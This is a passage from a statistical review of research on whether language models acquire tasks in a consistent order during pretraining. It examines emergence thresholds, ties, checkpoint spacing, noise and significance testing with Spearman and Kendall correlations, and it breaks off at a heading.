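Evanson and colleagues counted a probe as learned once a copy reached 90% of its final accuracy, and this definition may account for some of the disagreement. Guessing gives 50% on these probes, so a copy that finishes at 55% has a threshold of 49.5% and can pass it before it has learned anything. Any probe with a final accuracy below about 55.6% has this problem. Evanson and colleagues smoothed the curves before applying the threshold, which reduces the noise but doesn't move the threshold above chance.

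They also found that the order reflected how fast the copies improved on each probe. In each of the early, middle and late groups, 95% of the probes had begun to improve within the first 300 steps. A learning order in this sense ranks skills by when the copies finish learning them, even though the learning periods overlap almost completely.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) studied when models learn individual tokens in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and tracked predictions for a million tokens at specific positions in unseen text. They counted a token as learned when a smoothed curve of the model's prediction error had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum. The Pearson correlation between two runs' learning times, measured on a logarithmic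 scale of training steps, averaged 0.84. The correlation was higher, at 0.98, for which tokens remained hard at the end of training.

Whole curves were also similar across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. This is strong evidence that runs share a course of learning for predictions, but a token is much smaller than a task, and many tasks require several correct predictions in a row.

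Chang and colleagues also saw the phases that Michaelov and colleagues found across three network designs. Their models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at about training step 1,000, and later to the statistics of sequences of up to five words.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy followed similar curves across the seeds, with the main phases of learning at about the same steps. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their prediction error.

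Answers to individual questions were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Two runs can therefore be equally accurate on a set of questions but answer many of them differently.

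The peak near step 1,000 came after about 2 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a finding by Tigges and colleagues that several of the internal components behind simple abilities form in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues had little chance of ordering the very earliest abilities because their checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart.

The coefficients in these studies are on different scales, so they do not show that models learn images in a more consistent order than grammar.

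| Study | What the researchers compared | Items | Models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacohen and colleagues | Accessibility scores, averaged over networks | Over a million images | Groups of one design or of two designs | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* | Accuracies at matched stages | 67 grammar tests | Two sizes of one design | Above 0.9 |
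| Evanson and colleagues | Ranks of learning times | 64 probes | 48 seeds | Mean 0.743 |
| Chang and colleagues | Logarithms of learning times | 1 million tokens in context | 5 seeds | Mean 0.84 |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Answers to the same questions | Two sets of science questions | 10 seeds at each of 5 sizes | κ of about 0.5 late in training |
| Liu and colleagues | Ranks of emergence times | 91 tasks as described | 10 models, 4 families | Mean 0.81 |

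Only Evanson and colleagues and Liu and colleagues correlated the ranks of learning times for whole tasks. Surprisingly, Evanson and colleagues' 48 near-identical models agreed less on learning order than Liu and colleagues' ten models from different families, probably because of the tasks. The grammar probes are all of one type, and models may learn many of them at about the same time, while Liu and colleagues' tasks ranged from copying a string to reasoning problems.

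### Frequency and complexity

Evanson and colleagues offer two explanations for why models share a learning order. Models may learn a construction early because it is frequent in the training text, or because it is simple. These explanations are hard to separate because simple sentences are also more common than sentences with several nested clauses.

There is good evidence that frequency affects learning order. Chang and colleagues found that their models learned frequent tokens earlier, and the effect was stronger for tokens that often follow the few words before them. The models also learned tokens in shorter contexts slightly earlier. In the 2021 grammar study, models trained on different text agreed less, as expected if the frequency of a construction affects when a model learns it. But the agreement remained high, either because other factors matter too or because the relative frequency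 of constructions is similar in most English text.

A school curriculum offers an independent measure of complexity. Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024), in *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, wrote 4,900 arithmetic and algebra problems based on the American Common Core curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. They tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, Amber and Pythia 12B, and grouped the skills by grade into four bands. In all three models, accuracy rose sooner and stayed higher on skills from earlier grades.

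In the abstract of the August 2025 version, Mishra and colleagues write that the models' order "measurably correlates" with the curriculum. The main text supports this with curves for the four groups but gives no coefficient. The paper lists 44 skills in the abstract and 49 elsewhere. Because it compares models with a curriculum, it provides only indirect evidence about shared order, in that three models following the same curriculum would also resemble one another. The comparison also partly reflects accuracy levels. In an earlier version of the paper, Pythia 12B finished with at least 30% accuracy on only seven skills, so most of the others would never have emerged under an 80% threshold.

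Models often learned individual skills in a different order from the curriculum. They learned to evaluate whole-number powers, a sixth-grade skill, very early. Mishra and colleagues explain that powers of small numbers are easy to memorise. Schoolchildren could memorise them too, but they are taught them later. The skills that are simple for a model may therefore differ from those teachers consider simple, and may depend on which answers the model can get without a general method.

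The composite tasks of Liu and colleagues are the most direct 2026 evidence that complexity explains the learning order, because each composite adds a known operation to a simpler task. But they don't rule out frequency as an explanation either. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" takes one more operation than turning it into "running", and "RUNNING" is also likely to be much rarer in the training text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control how often each task appears in training, which Evanson and colleagues recommend as the next step.

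## How much does the answer depend on how emergence is dated?

The answer depends a great deal on how emergence is defined. In the appendix to their paper, Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison of nine models with four definitions of emergence, using the same tasks and accuracy curves each time. The mean Spearman's ρ over the 36 pairs of models was 0.86 under one definition and 0.50 under another.

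| Threshold | Mean ρ | Range over pairs | Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 to 0.955 | 0.716 |
| Absolute, 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 to 0.961 | 0.669 |
| Relative, 50% of the model's best accuracy | 0.528 | 0.085 to 0.866 | 0.085 |
| Relative, 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.500 | 0.077 to 0.773 | 0.077 |

The last column covers a single pair of models. They appear to learn tasks in broadly the same order when emergence is dated by absolute thresholds, but in unrelated orders when it is dated by relative ones.

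### Why relative thresholds give lower agreement

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds fail because they depend on each model's best accuracy. A weak model may reach such a threshold early without being able to do the task, while a stronger model "may never satisfy the same criterion".

The first half of this explanation is plausible. Suppose a weak model peaks at 8% on a translation task, while a strong model reaches 90%. The threshold for emergence, half of a model's best accuracy, is then 4% for the weak model and 45% for the strong one. The weak model may pass 4% at its first checkpoint, so translation counts as one of the first tasks it learned, although it never learned to translate.

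The second half can't be right under the paper's own definition, because every model reaches its best accuracy at some checkpoint and therefore also reaches any fraction of it. Tasks that never emerge under an absolute threshold tie for last place, but a relative threshold gives each of them its own date, which may reflect only small fluctuations near zero. If accuracy is zero throughout, the threshold is also zero, and the task comes first or last depending on whether the software requires accuracy to reach the threshold or to exceed it.

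If differences in best accuracy are the problem, relative thresholds should work well for models that end up equally good. Repeated runs of one model probably end up about equally good. Using relative thresholds, Evanson and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.743 between such runs, and Chang and colleagues found a mean of 0.84. These results are only weak evidence for the explanation, because runs of one model should agree better than different models under any definition.

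The individual pairs in Liu and colleagues' appendix are a closer test, and the result is mixed (own calculation from the paper's tables). Going from the absolute to the relative 50% threshold lowers the mean ρ among the three Pythia models only from 0.88 to 0.81, but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.17 between these models and the much stronger OLMo-2 13B, as the explanation predicts. However, the smallest and largest Pythia models differ in size by a factor of almost 30, and their ρ falls only from 0.82 to 0.75, while OLMo-2 7B and 13B are much closer in size and their ρ falls from 0.87 to 0.56. Something else must matter too, possibly the spacing of the checkpoints, because a strong model may reach half of its best accuracy on many tasks before the first or second checkpoint.

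The level of an absolute threshold also matters. With the stricter 80% rule, the mean ρ among OLMo-2 7B, OLMo-2 13B and OLMo-3 7B rises from 0.89 to 0.95, but the mean ρ between OLMo-2 1B and these three falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The likely reason for the drop is again that a small model has more tasks tied for last.

An absolute threshold marks when a model can do a task to a given standard, which is what an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability needs to know. A relative threshold marks when a model has made most of the progress it will ever make on a task. That can be interesting if the model eventually learns the task, but it means little if the model never does.

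### Thresholds close to guessing

Liu and colleagues write that their absolute thresholds are above chance for all tasks. This is true of the 80% threshold, but the 50% threshold equals chance on tasks with two plausible answers. For example, a model that guesses at random which of two people a pronoun refers to gets half of the items right.

Billa's 50% rule has the same problem, and the effect is visible in the results. One task is to say whether the first of two numbers is less than, equal to or greater than the second. If both numbers are random, a model that always answers "less" is right 45% of the time with one-digit numbers and 49.4% of the time with two-digit numbers, because two-digit numbers are rarely equal (own calculation). At the last checkpoint before the task counts as learned, the three smallest models are exactly 49% accurate on the two-digit version, so a little luck is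 enough to cross 50%. This would also explain why five of the six models "learned" to compare two-digit numbers before one-digit numbers, and the sixth learned both at the same step.

Parity has only two answers, so guessing gives 50%. Emergence times at the middle difficulty level range from step 600 to step 3,700, with no clear trend by model size, and may partly reflect when a model got three lucky scores in a row. Leaving out both tasks only lowers ρ from 0.95 to 0.94 in the earlier comparison of Billa's smallest and largest models, but a study with a higher share of such tasks could largely be measuring chance.

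### The cut-off and the measure

Studies of single words suggest that the exact cut-off can matter less than what researchers measure. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen dated words with the same halfway cut-off that Chang and colleagues later used for tokens. When Chang and Bergen tried other cut-offs in steps of 10%, nearly all their significant findings about which words models learn early kept the same direction.

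They also considered dating each word by the midpoint of a smooth curve fitted to its errors, but rejected this method. One curve fitted for the word "for" had an upper end of about 157,000, while random guessing gives an error of 14.9. The midpoint of that curve would place the word's emergence less than a billionth of a step into training.

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, compared several measures of whether a model knows a word, including how well it predicts the word where it belongs and how it treats the word where it doesn't. They counted a word as learned when its curve settled. Different cut-offs for how settled the curve had to be usually gave highly correlated dates, but most pairs of measures gave dates that were weakly or even negatively correlated. They mention that another group found important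 differences between cut-offs, so the agreement between cut-offs may not be general.

On the algorithmic tasks, Billa found that the log probability of the correct answer passes the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reaches 50%. Accuracy is typically between 0% and 15% when the log probability passes that midpoint. If the ratio were the same for every task, both measures would put the tasks in the same order, but it varies enough that the order could differ considerably.

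### Tasks that never emerge

Liu and colleagues tie all tasks that never emerge for last place, which can produce a high correlation even if the models learn the other tasks in unrelated orders.

Suppose that a share q of the tasks never emerges in either model, and that the order of the rest is random. Divide every rank by the number of tasks, so that ranks run from 0 to 1 and their mean is 1/2. The tasks that emerge have a mean rank of (1 − q)/2, which is q/2 below the overall mean. The tied tasks all have the rank 1 − q/2, which is (1 − q)/2 above it. Random order contributes nothing to the covariance on average, so only the distance between the two groups counts:

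covariance = (1 − q)(q/2)² + q((1 − q)/2)² = q(1 − q)/4

The variance of the ranks would be 1/12 without ties, and the tied group lowers it to (1 − q³)/12. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives

expected ρ = 3q(1 − q)/(1 − q³) = 3q/(3q + (1 − q)²)

The formula assumes many tasks, but even with ten it is off by less than 0.01. If the two models' orders of the emerged tasks have correlation r instead of being random, the numerator becomes 3q + r(1 − q)². For Kendall's τ-b and a random order, the same reasoning applied to pairs of tasks gives 2q/(1 + q).

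| Share that never emerges in either model | Expected ρ, rest in random order | ρ, rest in reverse order | Expected τ-b, rest in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.27 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.48 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

(Own calculation.) If half of the tasks never emerge, ρ is 0.71 even when the models learned the other half in exactly opposite orders.

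This illustrates what a tied group can do and does not describe what happened in Liu and colleagues' study. The best clue to the size of the tied group in that study is the 14 composite tasks that involve reversing a word, 15% of the 91 tasks, since accuracy on them usually stayed at zero. If exactly these 14 never emerged in two models, they alone would give an expected ρ of 0.39. An overall ρ of 0.81 would then require a ρ of about 0.69 among the other 77 tasks, which is still considerable agreement. If the tied group made up 30% of the tasks, which is conceivable for a pair of small models, the required ρ among the remaining tasks would be only 0.46.

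The tied group can also lower ρ. If one model never learns a fraction q of the tasks while the other learns them all, ρ can't exceed √(1 − q³), even if the models agree on everything else. When q is one half, this limit is 0.94. Statisticians have the same difficulty with data that contain many zeros. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) explains that ties make the attainable range narrower than −1 to 1, so the strength of an association can only be judged against the bounds of that range. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives such bounds for counts.

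Researchers can deal with tasks that never emerged in at least three ways. The simplest is to drop them, as Evanson and colleagues did with 32 of their 96 probes. The coefficient then describes only the order among learned tasks, and the problem in the table disappears. But this also discards real agreement between two models that fail at the same tasks. Dropping works best when every pair of models keeps the same tasks, as in Evanson and colleagues' study. If researchers drop tasks separately for each pair, a pair with a weak model keeps only a few easy ones, and its ρ isn't comparable with the others.

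Tying the tasks for last place preserves the models' agreement about which tasks they failed to learn, but it treats tasks whose order is unknown as equal. Tying is riskier when training stops early. Liu and colleagues followed the Pythia models for only 300 billion tokens, so a task that would have emerged at 400 billion is tied with tasks that might never have emerged. Billa stopped training the largest model at step 18,000, although the four models that learned the hardest version of multiplication did so between steps 43,000 and 56,000. Stopping early does no harm to the ranking there, because that was the only task the largest model hadn't learned.

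The third option is to treat the emergence time as censored, meaning it is known only to be later than the end of the observed training. Medical researchers do this with patients who are still alive when a study ends. A researcher can then count only the pairs of tasks whose order is known in both models, including pairs in which only one task emerged, since that one came first. Kendall's τ-b handles a tied last group in much the same way, so it is a better choice here than ρ. It still gives 0.33 when the same 20% of the tasks never emerge in either model and the rest are in random order, which is appropriate because both models learned the same 80% first.

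Dates can also be censored at the start of training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which studies how language models learn to use examples in their input, marks a date with "≤" when a model had already passed the threshold at its first public checkpoint.

These methods complement each other. If a study reports the coefficient for all tasks, the coefficient for the tasks that both models learned, and the share of tasks that never emerged, readers can see how much of the agreement comes from those unlearned tasks.

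### Gaps between checkpoints

About 20 checkpoints allow at most about 20 different emergence times, plus one group for tasks that never emerged, so ties are unavoidable with roughly 100 tasks. These ties can matter because tasks don't emerge evenly. If 91 tasks were spread evenly over the 21 groups, only about 4% of task pairs would be tied (own calculation), which would have little effect. But a large group at the first checkpoint, like a large group at the end, can produce a high ρ without any agreement on the order inside it.

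Coarse dating can also hide disagreements. In the earlier table of eight tasks, two orders that differed by swapping all four pairs of neighbours had a ρ of 0.90 and a τ of 0.71. If the two tasks in each pair emerged between the same two checkpoints in both models, they would tie, and ρ and τ-b would both be 1.

Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are too far apart to order the earliest abilities, but researchers could date these abilities more precisely for the Pythia models. For example, van der Wal and colleagues found that these models start to learn gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman, between steps 100 and 1,000, and the published checkpoints include steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000.

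Emergence times often span several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to space checkpoints closely at first and further apart later. Chang and colleagues steadily increased the interval from 100 steps at the start of training to 25,000 at the end. Baherwani and colleagues reduced the number of tests with a binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, then one in the middle of the half where the ability must have appeared, and so on, which finds the first success among 154 checkpoints in about eight tests. This works only if a model keeps succeeding after its first success. They confirmed this for their tasks, but it would often be false for noisy accuracy scores.

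### Noise in the accuracy scores

At least 18 of Liu and colleagues' simple tasks have 20 items or fewer, including two with ten and one with five. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on k items is √(p(1 − p)/k). For an accuracy of 80%, that is 13 percentage points with ten items, 9 with 20 and 3 with 180. A model whose true accuracy is 70% or 90% could easily score 80% on a ten-item task.

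The first crossing of a threshold is more likely to be a lucky score than an unlucky one, so these errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a ten-item task stays at 60% for five checkpoints. It has a 17% chance of getting at least eight items right at any one checkpoint, and a 60% chance of doing so at least once in five independent tests. Requiring three successes in a row would reduce the chance of such a false crossing to about 1%. Using 180 items instead of ten would reduce it to practically zero, even without that requirement (own calculation). Real tests aren't fully independent, since they reuse the same items and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but the direction of the bias is the same.

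The bias can even create a shared order, because small tasks get early dates more often than large ones in every model. In Liu and colleagues' study, copying and simple pronoun tasks have 20 items each and come first, while all the composite tasks have at least 165 and many come last. Copying is probably easier than most composite tasks, so the bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but a fair comparison would use the same number of items for each task.

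Requiring three checkpoints in a row excludes any task first learned at either of the last two, which is a drawback when there are only about 20 checkpoints. The alternative is to smooth the accuracy curves before applying the threshold. Evanson and colleagues averaged over six checkpoints, but with only 20 this would blur the dates considerably.

Researchers can estimate the noise in benchmark scores from a single training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that benchmarks whose scores varied more over the last few checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs with different starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between runs with different data orders (R² = 0.86).

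### How noise lowers a correlation

Random errors usually make two orders look less alike than they are. Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in the same 1904 paper in which he proposed correlating ranks. Suppose that each measured value is the true value plus an error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. The errors then leave the covariance between the two models unchanged on average but increase the variance of each. The reliability R of a set of measurements is the share of its variance that comes from the true values, and it is also the correlation to expect between two repeated measurements. The formula is

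observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

If the true correlation is 0.95 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.76. Dividing an observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities, gives an estimate of the true one.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on a warning that corrected correlations are not suited to significance tests and do not replace precise measurement. The corrected estimate can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

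For ranks, the formula is only an approximation, because errors in ranks depend on the true ranks. An error can only move the first task later and the last task earlier. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement error and rank correlations*, identify conditions under which errors pull Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ towards zero, and propose a correction designed for ranks. Errors that two models share may instead raise the correlation. For example, if the ten items of a task are unusually easy, the task is dated too early in both models.

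### Agreement between seeds as a ceiling

The best way to measure the reliability of a learning order is to retrain the model with a different seed, test it on the same tasks and date emergence the same way. The correlation between the two orders reflects both test noise and chance differences in training. Two different models can't be expected to agree better than repeated runs of each do, so the agreement between seeds is the upper limit for judging how well the models agree.

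The meaning of a ρ of 0.76 between two models therefore depends on how well seeds of the same model agree. If the seeds of each model agree at about 0.80, the two models' typical orders are almost the same, but if they agree at 0.98, the models learn in somewhat different orders.

In Billa's tables, the smallest model's emergence times in the baseline of a side experiment differ from those in the main table, so the baseline seems to come from a separate run. At the hardest level, the model learned addition at step 19,500 in that run instead of 7,500, which put it after modular arithmetic instead of before. The task orders of the two runs have a ρ of 0.95. Those of the smallest model's main run and the largest model, which has 370 times as many parameters, have a ρ of 0.97 (own calculation). On these eight tasks, changing the model's size changed the order no more than repeating the training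 did.

However, one repeated run is not enough to establish a ceiling. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that on some tasks, runs with different seeds fall into two separate groups, one that performs well and one that performs poorly. Two runs would make the order look more reliable than it is if they came from the same group, and less reliable than it is if they came from different groups.

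The ceiling must also come from the same tasks, threshold and checkpoints as the comparison. Evanson and colleagues' 0.743 can't serve as a ceiling for Liu and colleagues' models, whose mean ρ of 0.81 is higher. Liu and colleagues compared single runs, so we don't know whether 0.81 is close to the best possible agreement or well below it. Researchers could find out, at least for Pythia 410M, by running the 91 tasks on the ten seeds that van der Wal and colleagues published.

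## What can a p-value show with five, eight or a hundred tasks?

With five tasks, the usual significance test can detect a shared learning order only if two models agree perfectly. With eight, it can show that two orders are related, but not how closely. With a hundred, it detects even weak relations, so a tiny p-value does not imply strong agreement.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming the null hypothesis is true. For rank correlations, the null hypothesis is usually that the two orders are unrelated. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is at most 0.05.

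### Counting the possible orders

If the orders are unrelated, model B is equally likely to learn the tasks in any order, whatever order model A learned them in. With n tasks there are n! possible orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In an exact permutation test, the p-value is the share of these orders whose ρ with A's order is at least as far from 0 as the observed ρ. The test is two-sided because it counts both positive and negative values of ρ.

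Four tasks have only 24 possible orders, few enough to count by hand:

| ρ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The invented models A and B from the start of this report had a ρ of 0.8 on four tasks. Of the 24 possible orders of four tasks, four have a ρ of 0.8 or more and another four have −0.8 or less, so p = 8/24 = 0.33. This means that unrelated orders of four tasks produce a ρ at least as high as 0.8, or at least as low as −0.8, a third of the time.

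Without ties, n tasks can be ordered in n! ways. The most extreme results are perfect agreement and complete reversal, and each can occur in only one order, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/n!. For four tasks that is 0.083, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level.

| Tasks | Smallest possible p | Smallest ρ with p ≤ 0.05 | Fall in ρ if two neighbours swap |
|---|---|---|---|
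| 3 | 0.33 | none | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.083 | none | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.886 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 0.738 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.0000006 | 0.648 | 0.012 |
| 20 | below 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.450 | 0.0015 |

The values of ρ for six or more tasks come from *Critical values for Spearman's rank correlation coefficient*, and the rest are our own calculations. That source lists no 5% value for five tasks because it requires ρ to exceed the listed value, and ρ can't exceed 1. However, a ρ equal to the listed value is enough for significance at the 5% level. With six tasks, the listed value is 0.886, and 24 of the 720 possible orders have a ρ of at least 0.886 or at most −0.886, which gives p = 0.033.

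The last column shows how coarse ρ is when there are few tasks. If two orders are identical, swapping two neighbours in one of them adds 2 to Σd², which lowers ρ by 12/(n(n² − 1)). With five items, ρ can take only 21 values, as de Winter and colleagues point out. If two models learn five tasks in the same order, p is 0.017. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers ρ to 0.9 and raises p to 0.083. One task crossing its threshold a checkpoint late can therefore change whether the result is significant.

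A one-sided test counts only positive correlations, so it halves these p-values when there are no ties. Four tasks in the same order then give p = 1/24 = 0.042. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher predicted a shared order and chose the test before seeing the results. Switching to it because the two-sided test gave a p-value above 0.05 would double the tolerated rate of false positives.

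The same method works when there are ties, though the counts change. In the eight-task comparison of Billa's smallest and largest models, each model had one tied pair of tasks and ρ was 0.952. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match one model's ranks with the other's. Sixteen of them give a ρ of 0.952 or higher and 24 give −0.952 or lower, so p = 40/40,320 = 0.001 (own calculation). Eight tasks are therefore enough to show that these two orders are related.

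Twenty tasks have more than two quintillion possible orders, too many to list one by one. *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, Savicky's package for the statistics software R, uses a faster method to provide exact distributions for up to 22 items. The usual alternative is to compare the observed ρ with the values from a few thousand random shuffles. The number of shuffles then limits how small p can be, so ten thousand shuffles can't establish a p-value much below 0.0001, however strong the agreement.

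### Why software can return p = 0

Much common software uses an approximation instead of counting orders. It converts ρ into

t = ρ × √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails when n is small. The approximation works well for many tasks. But as ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches 0 and t grows without limit. At ρ = 1 the formula gives p = 0 for any number of tasks from three upwards, although unrelated orders of three tasks match perfectly one time in six.

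| Comparison | ρ | p from t approximation | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks in the same order | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Invented models A and B, four tasks | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Five tasks, one pair of neighbours swapped | 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| Billa's smallest and largest models, eight tasks | 0.952 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

(Own calculation, two-sided.) The approximate p-value is too small in all four cases, and with five tasks it makes a non-significant result look significant.

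The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library, warns that the p-value from its standard Spearman function is accurate only for more than 500 observations. It recommends a permutation test for smaller samples and gives an example with six items, where the approximate p is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. SciPy's newer function, spearmanrho, can compute exact p-values even with ties, but it uses the same approximation unless the user chooses a permutation method. Almost every study of learning order has fewer than 500 tasks, so researchers who use SciPy should run a permutation test instead of relying on the default.

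R's default p-values for Spearman's ρ are more accurate. According to the R Project's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*, they are exact for fewer than ten items, and R uses a more refined approximation for ten or more. That approximation is usually close. In one of Savicky's examples with ten items, the exact p is 0.05443 and the approximate one is 0.05445. But it can be far off when the correlation is extreme. In the bug report *cor.test(method = spearman, exact = TRUE) not exact (PR#14095)*, Simcha (2009) found that R gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for ten items in perfect order, while the exact one-sided value is 1/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. Both values are so small that the error wouldn't change anyone's conclusion, but such a p-value isn't a reliable measure of the strength of the evidence.

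Kendall's τ has the same smallest possible p-values as ρ, because it also equals 1 for only one order and −1 for only one order. Approximate p-values for τ can also be misleading. In an R Project example with nine lots of canned tuna, the exact one-sided p-value for τ is 0.060, while the large-sample approximation gives 0.048.

### Unrelated orders and zero correlation

A permutation test checks whether two orders are independent, meaning that a task's place in one gives no information about its place in the other. Researchers often read the result as a test of whether the correlation is zero, but two orders can be related even when ρ is zero.

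Suppose that tasks are sampled from a very large collection. Half of the collection emerges at the same relative place in both models. The other half is mirrored, so a task that is tenth from the start in one model is tenth from the end in the other. Over the whole collection, ρ is 0, but the orders are strongly dependent, because a task that comes very early in one model comes either very early or very late in the other. These extreme tasks pull ρ strongly up or down, so it varies more between samples than the permutation test assumes. In a large sample, its standard deviation is 1.34 times the assumed value, and a two-sided test at the 5% level wrongly indicates a correlation about 14% of the time (own calculation).

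*A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) simulated seven kinds of data with no correlation. The standard tests, including the ordinary permutation test, worked well when the two quantities were independent. When the quantities were dependent, the tests often had the wrong false-positive rate, and more data didn't help. For one kind of data, the t approximation's false-positive rate at a nominal 5% level was 6.3% with ten observations and 7.3% with 200. For another, with points spread evenly around a circle, the test rejected far too rarely, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% at ten observations.

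Their remedy is to divide ρ by an estimate of its variability before shuffling, and to do the same for every shuffled order. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of such tests, explains that for the ordinary correlation this adjustment keeps the test exact as a test of independence and also makes it a valid test of zero correlation in large samples. Yu and Hutson's version for ranks kept the false positive rate close to 5% in their simulations, even with ten observations.

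The problem matters mainly when ρ is close to the threshold for significance. It couldn't plausibly account for a ρ of 0.8 with ninety tasks. A researcher who reports a barely significant ρ of 0.2 should use the adjusted test, or claim only that the orders are not independent.

### How precisely the tasks measure agreement

A confidence interval is usually more informative than a p-value, because it gives a range of plausible strengths for the agreement. It treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger set and estimates ρ for that set. Intervals for correlations near 1 should be lopsided, since ρ has much more room to be lower than higher. Fisher's transformation deals with this by stretching the scale near 1:

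z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed the following standard error for z when ρ is Spearman's:

standard error = √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3))

To get a 95% interval, a researcher goes 1.96 standard errors above and below z and converts both ends back to correlations. For example, a ρ of 0.8 corresponds to z = 1.099. With eight tasks, the standard error is √(1.32/5) = 0.514, so the interval runs from 0.092 to 2.106 for z and from 0.09 to 0.97 for ρ.

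| Tasks | Observed ρ = 0.5 | Observed ρ = 0.8 | Observed ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.36 to 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.78 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.24 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

With eight tasks, a ρ of 0.8 is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from almost no relation to almost perfect agreement. Even the ρ of 0.95 between Billa's smallest and largest models is compatible with a ρ of about 0.65 over a larger set of similar tasks. These are our own calculations.

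The formula is an approximation, and a rough one below about ten tasks. Bonett and Wright checked it by simulation only for samples of 20 or more. At a true ρ of 0.8 and a sample size of 20, 95.8% of the intervals contained the true value, close to the intended 95%. They also assumed that some order-preserving transformation would make the data jointly normal. Emergence times with many tasks tied for last don't meet this assumption, so intervals for such data are less reliable.

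Researchers often choose their tasks by hand and include many variants of one skill. The tasks are then neither a random sample nor independent of one another, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the formula gives. For someone who cares only about these particular tasks, the interval doesn't apply, and the relevant uncertainty comes from noisy accuracy scores and differences between training runs.

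### How many tasks a claim needs

With three or four tasks, a study can describe the two learning orders but can't usefully test whether they are related. With five to seven, a significant result requires near-perfect agreement, and a non-significant one means very little. With eight to ten, a study can show that the orders are related but can't distinguish moderate agreement from strong.

With few tasks, a significance test also often misses real agreement. If ρ is 0.5 over a large set of tasks, a random sample of eight will give a ρ of at least the required 0.738 only about one time in five (own calculation from the same approximation). Finding no significant correlation among eight tasks is therefore little reason to conclude that the models learn in different orders.

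The number of tasks needed to support a claim about how strong the agreement is depends on which weaker correlations the researcher wants to rule out. If the observed ρ is 0.8, the confidence interval excludes 0.5 with 20 tasks, but excluding 0.7 takes almost 100 (own calculation). According to Bonett and Wright, at a ρ of 0.8, an interval 0.3 wide requires 35 observations, one 0.2 wide requires 72, and one 0.1 wide requires 269. Weaker correlations require far more data. At a ρ of 0.5, an interval 0.2 wide requires 246 observations.

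A sensible minimum is about twenty varied tasks for calling agreement strong, and seventy for comparing one reported ρ with another. Liu and colleagues' study, with 91 tasks, is large enough for some such comparisons. If the tasks are independent, the lowest ρ between two models, 0.64, has an interval of 0.48 to 0.76, and the highest, 0.93, has an interval of 0.89 to 0.96 (own calculation). These intervals don't overlap, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain why some pairs of models agree so much better than others.

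### Significant but weak

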